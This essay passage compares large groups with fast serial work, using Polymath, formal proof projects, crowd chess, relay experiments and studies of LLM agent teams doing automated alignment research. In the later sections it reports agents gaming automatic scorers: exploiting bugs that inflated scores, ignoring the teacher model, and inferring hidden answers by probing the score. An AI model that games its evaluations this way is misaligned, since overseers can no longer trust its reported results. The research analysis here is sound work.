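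The first draft of the resulting paper was 163 pages long, but nobody had to understand all of it during the research. Each group needed only the previous group's result, and participants soon had software that did some of the conversions automatically. Checking was harder to divide. Emmanuel Kowalski checked the whole draft line by line and found one minor mistake, and the referees then found a few more. He thought a similar paper written without a strong leader like Tao could have had serious errors, because loosely organised authors might not fully master every part of the argument.

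While the group was proofreading, James Maynard announced a bound of 600. He had deliberately avoided working too close to the project, but had found a way to make his own idea from several months earlier work. Green (2014), in *Bounded gaps between primes*, calls it a "much simpler proof". Maynard's proof didn't need the new estimates of how primes are distributed, which had been the hardest part of both Zhang's work and the project's. Maynard then joined the group, which lowered the bound to 246 after about eight more months.

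These events support Soares in some ways. Zhang and Maynard each made a conceptual advance by working mostly alone, and the group made its fastest progress by improving an existing argument. The bound made everyone's work easy to combine, but it was a poor measure of new ideas. The group lowered it 15,000-fold and Maynard lowered it less than eight-fold, but Maynard's method also worked for groups of three or more primes, which the earlier methods couldn't handle.

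The case fits Soares's view less well in other ways. Tao, who was leading the project, independently reached much the same idea as Maynard, and Maynard had read some of the project's posts while studying Zhang's proof. The group also found new ideas. In one part of the later work, participants needed a certain quantity to exceed 2. Over several weeks they raised it from 1.845 to 1.937 and then to 1.951, before finding a trick that raised it to 2.018. Philippe Michel, another participant, thought he and his colleagues would probably have forgotten their own technical improvement without a project to contribute it to.

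Although many people followed the project, Tao estimated that only a dozen or two were active in it. The project is therefore better evidence that twenty or so experts can divide a problem than that a thousand people can. Some other Polymath projects stalled when their first ideas ran into serious obstacles and people lost interest. Polymath's contributors mostly credit their success to a clear numerical goal, a problem that split into nearly independent parts, and Tao's leadership. Empirical alignment research often has the first two, at least when a team is working to improve a benchmark score.

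### Proofs that strangers can trust

Polymath projects relied on human moderators to review what people posted. In September 2024 Tao started a project far too large for moderators to review. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) describes how more than fifty people answered over 22 million mathematical questions in about seven months.

The questions concern operations that combine two things into one, as addition does with numbers. An operation may obey laws, such as the commutative law, under which *x* combined with *y* gives the same result as *y* combined with *x*. The participants listed the 4,694 simplest laws and asked, for each pair, whether every operation that obeys the first must also obey the second. This gives 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 questions.

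Contributors could choose a few questions and a method and start work without knowing what anyone else was doing. The project's software stopped people from claiming a task that someone else had already claimed. Contributors wrote their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument, so a proof from a stranger with no mathematics degree was as trustworthy as one from a professor. The checking mattered because many of the informal proofs contained serious errors.

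Most of the questions were easy. If one law implies a second and the second implies a third, then the first implies the third, which needs no separate proof. With this and similar shortcuts, participants had to prove only 10,657 of the roughly eight million true implications directly. A single counterexample is enough to show that an implication is false, and a computer search of very small examples settled 96 per cent of the false ones in 165 hours of processor time.

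About two dozen questions needed special constructions, and the hardest took several months. The final proof for that question required just over 4,000 lines of Lean from several contributors. The project therefore fit the pattern of Amdahl's law. People and computers could do an enormous amount of work in parallel, but a few problems largely determined when the project ended. A thousand more volunteers would have made little difference to the easy questions, and they might have helped with the hard ones, but only by thinking of better ideas.

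Lean also can't check whether contributors have proved the right thing. If someone writes a definition incorrectly, Lean will accept a valid proof of a useless statement, so experienced people had to review the definitions. These maintainers also had to train newcomers, create tasks and repair the software. Their work was a smaller bottleneck than checking every proof by hand would have been, but Bolan and colleagues say that starting with too few maintainers led to poor design choices. For example, participants developed a theory in Lean before they realised that Lean's standard library already contained it.

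Some of the tools are still useful. *Lattice of 456 semigroup varieties from equations of order up to 4* (2026) uses the project's software to convert the output of an automatic theorem prover into Lean, although parts of the paper's argument are not formalized.

The project's success shows that strangers can combine their work on a very large scale if a machine checks it. It doesn't show that mathematics in general can be divided this well, because the organisers chose a problem that suited a crowd. Some alignment claims might suit this approach, such as the claim that a program can't perform a certain action. Researchers couldn't yet use it to show that an AI system has good intentions, because they don't know how to state that claim precisely enough to prove it.

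### The World against a chess champion

In chess, many people can study every reply to the current move at the same time. But the moves have to come in order, so they can't know which position they will face ten moves later.

In 1999 Microsoft hosted an online game between Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, and a team called the World, which anyone could join. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part. They had a day to discuss each move, then played the one with the most votes. Irina Krush, a 15-year-old American who was one of four young official advisers, coordinated much of the public analysis. Kasparov won after 62 moves over four months, and said he had put more effort into this game than into any other.

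Choosing moves by vote caused problems near the end. One participant claimed to have cast fraudulent votes for a disputed move. Later, Krush's recommendation didn't appear on the website in time, and the voters chose a different move. They resigned four moves later. The team's best analysis could therefore go unused if it didn't reach most voters within a day.

Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-ranked player, faced a larger crowd on Chess.com in 2025. TarjeiJS, in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*, counts 508,000 votes and more than 30,000 forum comments over six weeks. The pieces on the back row began in a random order, so voters couldn't rely on memorised openings. Each side had 24 hours per move, according to the American broadcaster KIRO 7, and five experienced players coached the World. The game ended in a draw after 32 moves.

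The crowd nearly lost much earlier, on the fifth move, when 35 per cent of voters chose a move that would have given away a piece. The move that won the vote was only 700 votes ahead, and the average was about 16,000 votes per move. TarjeiJS quotes one of the coaches, Dane Mattson, as saying that the team then became more organised and began looking for tempting bad moves in advance. Carlsen thought the World had played soundly but hadn't always chosen the most enterprising moves.

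Most of the 143,000 players would have lost to Carlsen quickly on their own, so the draw is some evidence that many weaker players can match a strong one. But the coaches were strong players, and any voter could have secretly consulted a chess program much stronger than Carlsen. Two games also aren't enough to show that the World did better in 2025 because its team was bigger. Carlsen had drawn a similar game against a newspaper's readers in 2002, when he was 11.

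Both games are useful mainly as evidence about voting. They don't compare having more people with working faster, because the champion and the crowd had similar amounts of time. Voting is an easy way to combine thousands of opinions, but it selects the most popular move, which is the best one only if enough voters can recognise it. The World's advisers mattered because they checked moves for people who couldn't check them well themselves. If alignment researchers voted on which theory to pursue, they would need similar advisers, and they might wait years to find out whether the advice was good.

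### Ten minutes each

Between September and November 2018, Ought, a research organisation that studied how to divide thinking into small pieces, ran the closest human test of many short efforts against one long effort. Ought wanted to know whether Christiano's amplification proposal could work. *Solving math problems by relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) describes the experiment.

The problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people solve by writing programs. One asks how many ways there are to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. The first player had ten minutes to make notes in a shared document and start writing code. A new player, who had seen none of this work, then took over for ten minutes. The relay continued until somebody found the correct answer, which the website could confirm immediately.

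The relay involved 103 programmers, who started 40 problems, spent 48 hours on them, and solved four. One person working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes for each problem. Even at 90 minutes each, that person could have solved 32 problems in 48 hours, so the relay looks at least eight times less efficient.

That comparison is somewhat unfair to the relay. The organisers spread the players thinly, and only 25 of the 40 problems had chains of more than five people. Some of the unsolved problems were probably close to completion. On one, the players' answer was wrong by about one part in a hundred million. Goldhaber and Evans also had no control group of people solving the same problems alone, and they point out that practised players might have developed better ways to divide the work. They conclude only that relays of inexperienced players are probably less efficient on problems of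 this kind.

The failures in individual relays are more informative than the total. The longest relay had 41 players, who together spent almost seven hours on one problem. They made substantial progress but never fixed a mistake in one line of code, because nobody could understand the whole program well enough in ten minutes to find it. One participant recalled receiving ten pages of notes and spending the entire turn reading them. The same person made good progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime.

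The length of a turn matters so much because players spend part of it reading the notes. If reading takes eight minutes of a ten-minute turn, each player adds two minutes of useful work, and a one-hour problem takes 30 players and five hours. If reading takes all ten minutes, the players never finish. Some players tried to reduce the reading by labelling notes that others could skip, or by spending a turn tidying the document. A commenter suggested that one player in every few should only organise information for the rest.

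The relay players worked one after another rather than in parallel. They had as much serial time as they needed, but no single person kept an understanding of the problem from start to finish. The relay therefore tests the importance of continuity, which a thousand researchers with one year each would have much less of than twenty researchers with fifty years each. Continuity should make less difference for real researchers than in the relay, because someone who needs three months to learn a project still has nine months of a year left to work on it.

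Ought (2020) later tested whether people who each see one step of an argument can judge the whole. An expert read a film review and made a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false. The expert then supported the claim with smaller claims and short quotations, and another expert added quotations that might undermine them. Participants who hadn't read the review each judged one step, and the claim counted as true only if every step seemed valid.

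Without supporting arguments, participants did no better than chance. With the longest arguments, the method accepted ten of the 24 true claims and only one of the 25 false ones. But Ought chose the rules for combining judgements after seeing the results, and under another plausible rule the method accepted nine false claims and rejected 12 true ones. Participants often disagreed about the same step, and they had particular trouble noticing when important evidence was missing. Some true claims were hard to support with short quotations because the evidence was spread through the whole review.

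The experiment was small and its task unusual, but the difficulty is relevant to conceptual alignment research. If each reviewer checks one step of an argument that a system is safe, they may all approve their steps without noticing a missing consideration that would have been obvious to someone who had thought about the whole argument.

### Checking and joining

| Project | Checking a contribution | Joining it to the rest | Result |
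|---|---|---|---|
| OS/360 | Often possible only when the parts ran together | Expensive | Extra programmers delayed it, according to Brooks |
| Uranium enrichment | By measurement | Easy, since one plant could feed the next | Three imperfect methods succeeded together |
| COVID-19 vaccines | By counting infections over several months | Unnecessary, since one good vaccine was enough | Authorised vaccine in under a year |
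| Polymath's eighth project | By expert readers, with computers for the numbers | Easy within Zhang's approach | Bound fell from 70 million to 4,680 |
| Equational Theories Project | By computer | Easy | All 22 million questions answered |
| Chess against the World | By analysis, which many voters couldn't do | Easy, by vote | One loss and one draw |
| Ought's relay | Easy for the final answer but hard for unfinished work | Hard in ten minutes | Four of 40 problems solved |

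People working together on one problem need to be able to check answers quickly and combine their work easily, and the first doesn't guarantee the second. Relay players could confirm a final answer in seconds, but this didn't help the forty-first player find a mistake in someone else's code. A large group benefits from checking only if it can check the intermediate steps too. So even with a perfect test of whether a finished AI system was aligned, a thousand researchers might still struggle to build on one another's partial results.

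Seven projects are too few to prove that these two requirements explain the results. The projects also differ in budget, difficulty and the ability of the people involved, and famous projects are more likely than forgotten ones to have succeeded. Organisers who need volunteers also tend to pick problems that suit volunteers. But the explanation is plausible, because in most of these cases we can identify when the work stopped combining well, such as when IBM's programmers put their parts together or when Krush's advice failed to reach the voters.

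The requirements can also change as tools improve. Before proof assistants, nobody could have safely combined so many proofs from strangers. But Lean's developers began work in 2013, 11 years before the Equational Theories Project started, and other volunteers spent years building its mathematical library. A field may have to wait for a few people to build the tools before it can use a thousand researchers at once.

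## Experiments on language models that reason longer or in greater numbers

Researchers can change how a language model's work is arranged while keeping its ability and the total labour the same. A similar experiment on a mathematician is impossible, because it would mean giving her a year on a problem, erasing her memory of it, and then giving fifty copies of her a week each. A model writes tokens one after another, and each token can depend on all the earlier ones. Researchers can use a million tokens for one chain of reasoning, for 100 separate attempts of 10,000 tokens each, or for a team of agents, which are models that can use tools such as a web browser and send one another messages.

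These experiments test whether a thousand steps that build on one another achieve more than a thousand separate steps. That possibility is the main reason to expect twenty fast researchers to outperform 1,000 ordinary ones. The experiments don't make the model think faster, so a long chain of reasoning takes longer than a short one.

### Problems that more processors can't shorten

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) argues that more parallel computation isn't enough for many important problems in machine learning, because they require steps that depend on earlier ones. The argument relies on complexity theory, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size.

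One person needs 999 additions to sum 1,000 numbers, but 500 people can do it in ten rounds by adding the numbers in pairs, then adding the results in pairs, and so on. With enough people, a million numbers take only twenty rounds. Complexity theorists call a problem parallel if the number of rounds can grow about this slowly, no faster than a power of the logarithm of the problem's size. The number of processors must grow no faster than a power of the size itself. Liu and colleagues call any other problem inherently serial.

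Their simplest example of a serial problem is Rule 110, a procedure for colouring rows of cells black or white. Eight rules determine each cell's colour from the colours of three cells in the row above. A thousand people could colour one row at once, but they can't colour the second row before the first exists, and nobody knows a general way to skip far ahead. Mathematicians have proved that Rule 110 can imitate any computer, so a fast shortcut for it would also speed up every other problem that a computer can solve in a reasonable number of steps.

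Most experts believe that no such shortcut exists, but this is unproven. The definition of "inherently serial" is also weaker than the term suggests. A problem would still qualify if parallel work could cut a million steps to a thousand, which would be very useful in practice. Liu and colleagues point out that the theory concerns the hardest cases of a problem, so a parallel method might solve most cases that arise in practice, or give good enough approximations. For still harder problems, the total amount of computation matters more than its order.

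The theory applies quite directly to language models. A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a limited number of dependent steps before writing the next token. When the model writes out its reasoning (a *chain of thought*), each token becomes an input to the next, so this limit no longer applies. A wider network could in principle replace these sequential steps, but its width would often have to grow exponentially.

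### One long chain or many short ones

*Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) introduces a task to measure the trade-off. The model receives a randomly ordered list of connections between numbered points, which form two separate networks. It must identify which of two end points is in the same network as a given starting point.

In the simplest version, each network is a single path. Mirtaheri and colleagues assume that each step of reasoning can look up only the neighbours of one point. If the paths are 100 steps long, 99 look-ups always give the answer, but with 49 or fewer the chance of being right is exactly one half. A chain half as long as necessary therefore does no better than guessing, and taking a vote among many such chains doesn't help.

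A harder version has several stages, each with a short route, a long route and a dead end. Mirtaheri and colleagues trained small models on different ways of writing out the search. A model trained to write only the shortest route had to guess at every junction, and its chance of guessing them all correctly was about 1 in 48 with three stages and 1 in 768 with five. Each further stage quadruples the number of short attempts needed but only slightly lengthens a chain that explores and turns back when it gets stuck. A model trained to explore this way solved the five-stage networks perfectly.

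Three larger models, each with about 32 billion parameters, behaved similarly on a two-stage network. They needed roughly 1,000 tokens to do better than guessing, and extra attempts helped only after that. Mirtaheri and colleagues note that extra attempts eventually become a better use of computation than lengthening the chain further.

The short chains in these tests couldn't share information. If they could, a thousand of them could each take one point and note where its connections lead. In each round, every chain could then copy the notes of the chain at the far end of its known stretch of the path, doubling the length of that stretch. A path of 1,000 steps would take about ten rounds, so the task counts as parallel by Liu and colleagues' definition. Long chains have an exponential advantage over short attempts made in isolation, whereas researchers read one another's papers.

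### Equal budgets on ordinary problems

Long chains also do well on many standard tests. *The Sequential Edge* (Sharma and Chopra, 2025) compared two ways of using the same number of tokens, testing five open models on three difficult reasoning benchmarks. In one, the model answered each question several times independently, and its most common answer was used. In the other, it produced fewer chains of attempts, with each attempt building on the one before. The sequential method was more accurate in 95.6 per cent of configurations, by up to 46.7 per cent.

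*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports a similar result for tasks that require a model to carry out many steps in a row without error. The researchers used voting to choose among short answers from the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, generating enough answers to match the number of tokens used by step-by-step reasoning. Voting helped only slightly, while step-by-step reasoning helped a great deal. They contrast this with mathematics, where earlier work had found voting competitive. However, Liu and colleagues cite newer results in which longer chains of reasoning beat voting on four mathematics benchmarks too.

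Other results favour several attempts. In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025), researchers had models answer each question many times. On mathematics benchmarks, the answers with the shortest reasoning were on average between 2.2 and 15.7 percentage points more accurate than randomly chosen ones, depending on the model. Across all benchmarks, the answers with the longest reasoning were between 5.4 and 18.8 points less accurate. The longer reasoning may not have caused the errors, since a model may write more when it is already failing to solve a problem, but the results are still a good reason not to rely on one long attempt. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) cites studies in which a single chain of reasoning did worse, beyond some length, than parallel attempts with the same budget. In another study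 it cites, setting an agent to reason harder gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 combinations of model, agent and benchmark.

According to *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026), more attempts also have limits, because once a model has answered the questions it was already likely to get right, each new success often takes exponentially more computation.

Some of the disagreement probably comes from how researchers combine the attempts. Suppose a model gives the right answer 20 per cent of the time and the same wrong answer 40 per cent of the time. A vote among 1,000 attempts will almost certainly choose the wrong answer. But 20 independent attempts have about a 99 per cent chance of including a right answer, which somebody who can check answers could then pick out. Sharma and Chopra compared long chains with voting, so their result is weaker evidence against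 a large group that can recognise a good answer when one of its members finds it.

### Long sessions

Research takes longer than answering an exam question, so tests in which agents work for hours are more relevant. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems on four benchmarks, with budgets of 100,000 to 100 million tokens per problem, and rated the results on the Elo scale used in chess. The best of ten independent attempts beats a single further attempt with odds of ten to one, which corresponds to 400 Elo points, so repeated attempts gain 400 points for every tenfold increase in budget. A long session gained points faster than this at first, because the agent could build on its own work. Later it gained them more slowly, and starting again would have been better.

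*ResearchGym* (2026), which tested agents on a set of real AI research tasks, reports that their gains usually levelled off after about nine hours. The agents then spent much of their remaining budget on retries, debugging and experiments similar to ones they had already run, apparently because they lost track of their work as the record of it grew.

Adding agents doesn't prevent this slowdown. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), four agents working separately achieved an average best score 21 per cent higher than a single agent's on one programming task, but did no better than a single agent on another task, nanochat-autoresearch. On the programming task, the four agents improved by only 1.2 per cent in the second half of their budget. Letting agents communicate didn't prevent the slowdown either. On a different task, a team whose members communicated and periodically cleared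 their sessions finished 15 per cent ahead of the separate agents.

These plateaus show that present agents use long sessions poorly, not that serial time has little value. A person usually understands a problem better after a year of work than after a month, whereas an agent may understand it worse after twelve hours than after nine. Agents that clear their sessions but keep their results still work serially, because each new session starts from the last one's results.

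When experiments are slow, running them side by side can remove much of the waiting. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Meta in which eight agents, each with its own processor, take promising programs from a shared collection, change them and return them. A single agent that waits for each result may test only one to 20 programs a day on demanding tasks, and eight processors allow about eight times as many tests. On 30 machine-learning competitions, the system ranked on average above 81.5 per cent of entrants after 24 hours and above 83.1 per cent after 72. The extra two days brought a small gain, though moving up the ranking is harder near the top.

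### Dividing one budget among several agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams in 260 configurations, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Some teams had a coordinator, some debated as equals, some did both, and in others the members worked separately. Every configuration had the same total budget, so each member of a team had a smaller budget than an agent working alone.

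| Task | Success rate of a single agent | Change with the best kind of team | Change with the worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

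Averaged over all teams and tasks, the change was −0.3 per cent. In financial analysis, one agent could study regulatory news while a second read company filings and a third looked at operations, and the coordinator then combined their findings. Making an object in Minecraft involves looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting the object, in that order. A coordinator split this among three agents. One looked up the recipe, another checked a list of materials that everyone could already see, and only the third did any necessary work. The messages between them used up part of the budget.

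The most reliable pattern was that teams helped less when a single agent was already good at the task. They tended to lower performance once a single agent succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time.

The contrast between finance and Minecraft fits the argument that dependent steps limit what a group can do. But the size of the losses is weak evidence about the effect of hiring more researchers, because Kim and colleagues divided a fixed amount of labour among the agents, whereas a laboratory that goes from one researcher to four has four times as much. The budgets were also tiny, averaging 4,800 tokens per trial. When agents worked separately, the system joined their answers together without choosing the best. Those teams had the worst results on most tasks, but this doesn't show what many separate attempts can achieve when a good judge picks among them.

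Kim and colleagues also mixed stronger and weaker models in a small experiment on web searches. Mixed teams with a coordinator scored on average 12.6 percentage points lower than teams of only strong models. Mixed teams that debated gained 2.0 points, which Kim and colleagues attribute largely to the stronger member. The ability of the agents doing the work mattered more than the coordinator's.

In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) had between one and 32 agents write the same web applications. Each agent used fewer tokens as the number of agents rose to about eight, then more beyond that, while total token use grew throughout. Wu and colleagues treat eight as the efficient size, but this part of their study didn't measure whether the applications got better, so it can't show that adding more agents was wasteful.

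### A hundred agents for twelve hours

The closest study so far to the experiment Trammell proposed is *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), in which up to 100 agents worked on the same problem for a fixed time. The study used 12 tasks, such as speeding up programs for AI chips, writing computer-checked proofs and designing structures. A program could score every attempt. Most of the agents were copies of Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model, and each worked for 12 hours.

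Wang and colleagues first ran agents separately and kept the best result. Twenty agents achieved 60 to 94 per cent of the gain that about 100 achieved. They then let agents post notes on a shared forum. A single team's score rose at first as the team grew, but it fell between 64 and 100 agents on all four tasks where they tried teams that large. On those four tasks, the best of ten teams of ten beat the team of 100 by 8 to 30 per cent. It also beat the best of 100 separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks, and by an average of 27 per cent across all 12. On one task, writing a computer-checked version of a difficult proof, the best of 100 separate agents scored 19 out of 100 and the best team of ten scored about 55.

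The rule for the best of many normally distributed scores explains most of this. If single attempts have an average score μ and a standard deviation σ, the expected best of N attempts is roughly

μ + σ√(2 ln N).

On a task of classifying the points of a network, a single agent averaged 52 with a standard deviation of about 12, and a team of ten averaged 79 with a standard deviation of 8.5. An exact version of the rule predicts about 82 for the best of 100 agents and 92 for the best of ten teams. Working together raises μ, which adds directly to the predicted score, while having a tenth as many attempts lowers the score only slightly because the last term grows slowly. One team of 100 is a single attempt, so it gets no benefit from the last term. On nine of the 12 tasks, the rule correctly predicted whether teams or separate agents would win.

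On the same task, Wang and colleagues compared extra time with extra agents. Doubling an agent's time from six hours to 12 raised its average score by 0.7 points, from 52.0 to 52.7. Using two agents that shared notes for six hours, which is also 12 agent-hours in total, raised it by 5.4 points. This is unusually direct evidence that more workers can be better than more time, but it comes from one task and from a model whose scores had almost stopped improving in long sessions.

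The study also tested whether many weaker models can match a few stronger ones. A team of ten small models cost about as much as one or two agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a much more capable model from OpenAI. On the proof task, one strong agent did better than one weak team. But eight weak teams could be run for the price of five strong agents, and their expected best score was 52.0, compared with 47.9 for the strong agents. The weak teams won on four of the eight tasks that allowed this comparison. The strong agents' results varied little between runs, so running more of them added little. Eighty small models could therefore replace five strong agents on about half of these tasks, provided that a program could identify the best result.

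The teams' organisation mattered as well as their size. Teams of equals did better than teams in which one agent assigned the work, whereas teams with a coordinator did best in Kim and colleagues' financial task, perhaps because that task had obvious parts to assign.

We can't calculate a parallelization exponent from these results because a score out of 100 isn't a rate of progress. Going from 80 to 90 may be much harder than going from 50 to 60, and the best teams reached the maximum score on some tasks.

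### Copies, scorers and people

Because copies of one model share their biases, these experiments may underestimate what a large and varied group of human researchers can do. Trammell expects that developers could eventually train AI teams to be more varied than human teams. Mixing different models didn't help much in Kim and colleagues' web-search experiment, though they tried only 13 combinations on one benchmark.

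Other differences make the experiments too favourable to large groups. Copies are easier to coordinate than people and don't compete over whose result is used. Above all, the tasks have known answers or automatic scorers, which conceptual alignment research lacks.

Even an automatic scorer can mislead a group that produces many candidates. Hambardzumyan and colleagues describe earlier research agents that reported their own scores and sometimes exploited the measure or benefited from a bug that inflated their scores. Choosing those agents' final programs by true test score would have raised the share of runs that won a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points. The more candidates a group produces, the more likely one is to look excellent because of a scoring error. Hambardzumyan and colleagues dealt with this by hiding the answers from their agents and keeping a separate set of data for the final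 choice, which is possible only when somebody has the answers.

None of these experiments varied a model's speed while holding the deadline fixed, which would be the closest test of a few fast researchers against many slow ones. Developers could run 20 copies of a model on faster hardware and 1,000 copies on slower hardware, so that both groups produced the same number of tokens in 12 hours. Each fast copy would need a way to keep track of a much longer session, or it would reach the plateau within the first hour.

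## Evidence from alignment research itself

By a rough count, 300 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2022 and 600 in 2025. Another 500 or so worked on non-technical questions such as policy. The 1,000 ordinary researchers in the comparison with 20 fast ones would outnumber the whole technical field. Matching the 20 fast researchers would take about six times the technical field's 2025 headcount if the parallelization exponent is 0.75, and nearly 600 times if it is 0.4.

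Nobody seems to have measured what the doubling achieved. Under the power law, it should have made progress 1.7 times as fast at an exponent of 0.75 and 1.3 times as fast at 0.4. To tell which is closer, we would need a better measure of progress than the number of papers, since twice as many people can write twice as many papers without learning twice as much. AI models also improved enormously over those years, which gave safety researchers better tools and new behaviour to study, so even if we knew the field had sped up, we couldn't credit all the gain to the new people.

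The field could keep growing. AI safety fellowship programmes expect 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, several times the number of technical researchers in 2025, though many graduates may not find research jobs. Many programmes accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants, but the same person can apply to several programmes, and many programmes take fewer fellows than they have room for. The low acceptance rates therefore don't mean that there are more than 30 good candidates for every place.

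Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they have far more promising research directions than people to pursue them. If so, their part of the field is still well below Trammell's ceiling. But they are talking mainly about well-specified problems. On less well-specified problems, the value of extra people depends more on whether anyone can tell which of their contributions are good.

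### Sorting a thousand contributions

Carlsmith's distinction between empirical and conceptual alignment research addresses this issue directly. Some empirical work has a simple score, such as how often a model cheats on its tasks. A thousand people can each submit a method for lowering that score, and a program can rank the methods overnight. Most empirical work is more like ordinary science, where people must judge whether an experiment was well conducted and what its results mean. They can still test rival interpretations with further experiments, and experts in such fields have a fairly good record of reaching agreement.

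Conceptual research includes work on what an agent is, how AI might become dangerous, and whether a large body of evidence makes a good case that a system is safe. In this kind of research, no later result shows who was right. Carlsmith reports that some people consider conceptual research almost the only alignment work that matters, while others consider it almost irrelevant. Researchers who disagree this much would have trouble choosing the best of a thousand theories or noticing that two of them fit together.

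Researchers also judge work partly by how it was produced. They may trust a colleague's long argument because they know the colleague is careful and trying to get the answer right. Carlsmith points out that people have less evidence of this kind about AI systems. Researchers would also have less of it about hundreds of newcomers, so a field that grows quickly has to rely more on checking the work itself.

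Dividing up the checking may not be enough, because the threshold problem could apply to reviewers as well as inventors. Carlsmith doubts that a giant team of average workers from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, could evaluate new string theory research, even with the job split into many small parts and AI systems debating the relevant points for them.

He hopes that plentiful empirical work could still help with the conceptual part by improving the methods for judging research in general. For instance, developers could test whether debates between AI systems lead people to correct conclusions, or study how an AI system's behaviour carries over from tasks people can check to tasks they can't. Better tools for looking inside models might also reveal whether a system was trying to mislead its reviewers. With these methods, people could start to trust AI systems with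 conceptual research.

Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that building AI systems able to match the best human alignment researchers won't require major conceptual advances, although he expects that reaching safe superintelligence will require some. His plan has its own critical path, because developers can't rely on the improved methods until the experiments have tested them. He also concedes that the experiments are hardest to run in areas like philosophy, which lack agreed right answers to check the results against.

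### Nine agents and one score

AI companies have begun to test the first stage of such a plan. In April 2026, Anthropic published a study by Wen and colleagues of "weak-to-strong supervision", in which a weak AI model trains a stronger one. The weak model stands in for people who will have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The strong model scores 0 if it ends up no better than its teacher, and 1 if it does as well as if it had been trained on correct answers.

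Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting four existing methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic language model, then worked for five days and reached 0.97. The copies shared their findings on a forum, worked a combined 800 hours, and cost about $18,000.

The agents had a head start over the two researchers because they began with working code for the earlier methods. They also worked more hours. If the researchers worked eight hours a day, they spent 112 hours on the problem, a seventh of the agents' total. The gap between 0.23 and 0.97 therefore reflects the agents' head start and extra hours as well as any difference in ability.

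Part of the gain was also specific to the test. On problems the agents hadn't worked on, the best method scored 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in programming. The second-best method scored 0.75 in mathematics but made programming results worse. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading methods on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect they didn't adapt the method well enough, since they tried only one way of getting the model's initial judgements.

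The experiment varied how different the agents' starting points were, but not their number, speed or ability. Each member of one team of nine received a different vague suggestion, such as looking inside the model or reweighting its training data, while another team of nine received none. The team without suggestions soon settled on similar ideas and scored almost three times as high as the human researchers, while the team with suggestions scored more than four times as high. This supports Trammell's warning about shared biases, because nine copies that all try the same thing are worth fewer than nine independent researchers.

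Anthropic suggests that generating many ideas might make up for a lack of "research taste", the ability to tell which ideas are likely to work. This is one of the clearest arguments for using many weaker researchers, and the result gives it some support. But the agents could submit unlimited answers and see the score for each, so they needed little taste to find out which ideas had worked. Without such a score, someone with research taste would have to review every idea.

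Some high scores were worthless. On the mathematics problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right and told the strong model to choose it, ignoring the teacher. Agents also worked out some of the hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and seeing whether the score rose. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks. They conclude that the main bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing ideas to designing tests that agents can't exploit.

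They also say that thousands of agents could "in principle" compress months of human research into hours. They didn't test this, and their own setup suggests a limit. Each agent worked for about 89 hours, and a training run took up to two hours. If a typical run took one hour, each agent could learn from dozens of results, one after another. Running 800 agents for one hour would use the same amount of labour, but every agent would have to choose its experiment before seeing anyone's results.

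### Ten failures and 28 human researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) applied a similar approach to ten problems, including deception, sycophancy and jailbreaks. For each problem, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train a small model to behave better. Each agent read the literature and the other agents' results, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, and received a score. The agents repeated this process for up to 48 hours. A separate program rejected any method that noticeably damaged the model's other abilities.

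The score was the share of the gap to perfect behaviour that a method closed, averaged over several benchmarks so that a method got no credit unless it improved on all of them. According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the problem. The best methods also improved behaviour on a benchmark that the agents never saw and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

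For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the ten problems. They had up to eight hours for each proposal. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human proposal, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to do so.

The agents and the human researchers spent similar amounts of time. Five agents working for 6.4 hours put in 32 hours, and the researchers made just over four proposals per problem, which at eight hours each comes to about 34 hours. The large difference is that the agents could see how each method performed before designing the next, while the people had to submit a plan without testing it. On three of the seven problems, no human proposal scored above zero without damaging the model's other abilities. A researcher who had seen that result might have fixed the fault quickly.

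So part of the agents' advantage may come from doing several steps in sequence, each building on the last. That would be evidence for the value of serial work, but the experiment can't separate this effect from differences in ability or the benefit of many attempts. The agents' reported score for each problem was the best of about 150, which tends to be too high because the scores are noisy. On deception, Anthropic compares averages of 85 per cent for the agents' runs and 20 per cent for six human proposals, but reports on the same page that the agents' best method was only 20 per cent ahead of the best human one. Chen and colleagues see the contest as evidence for a division of labour, in which agents find promising methods and people refine them, rather than as a direct comparison.

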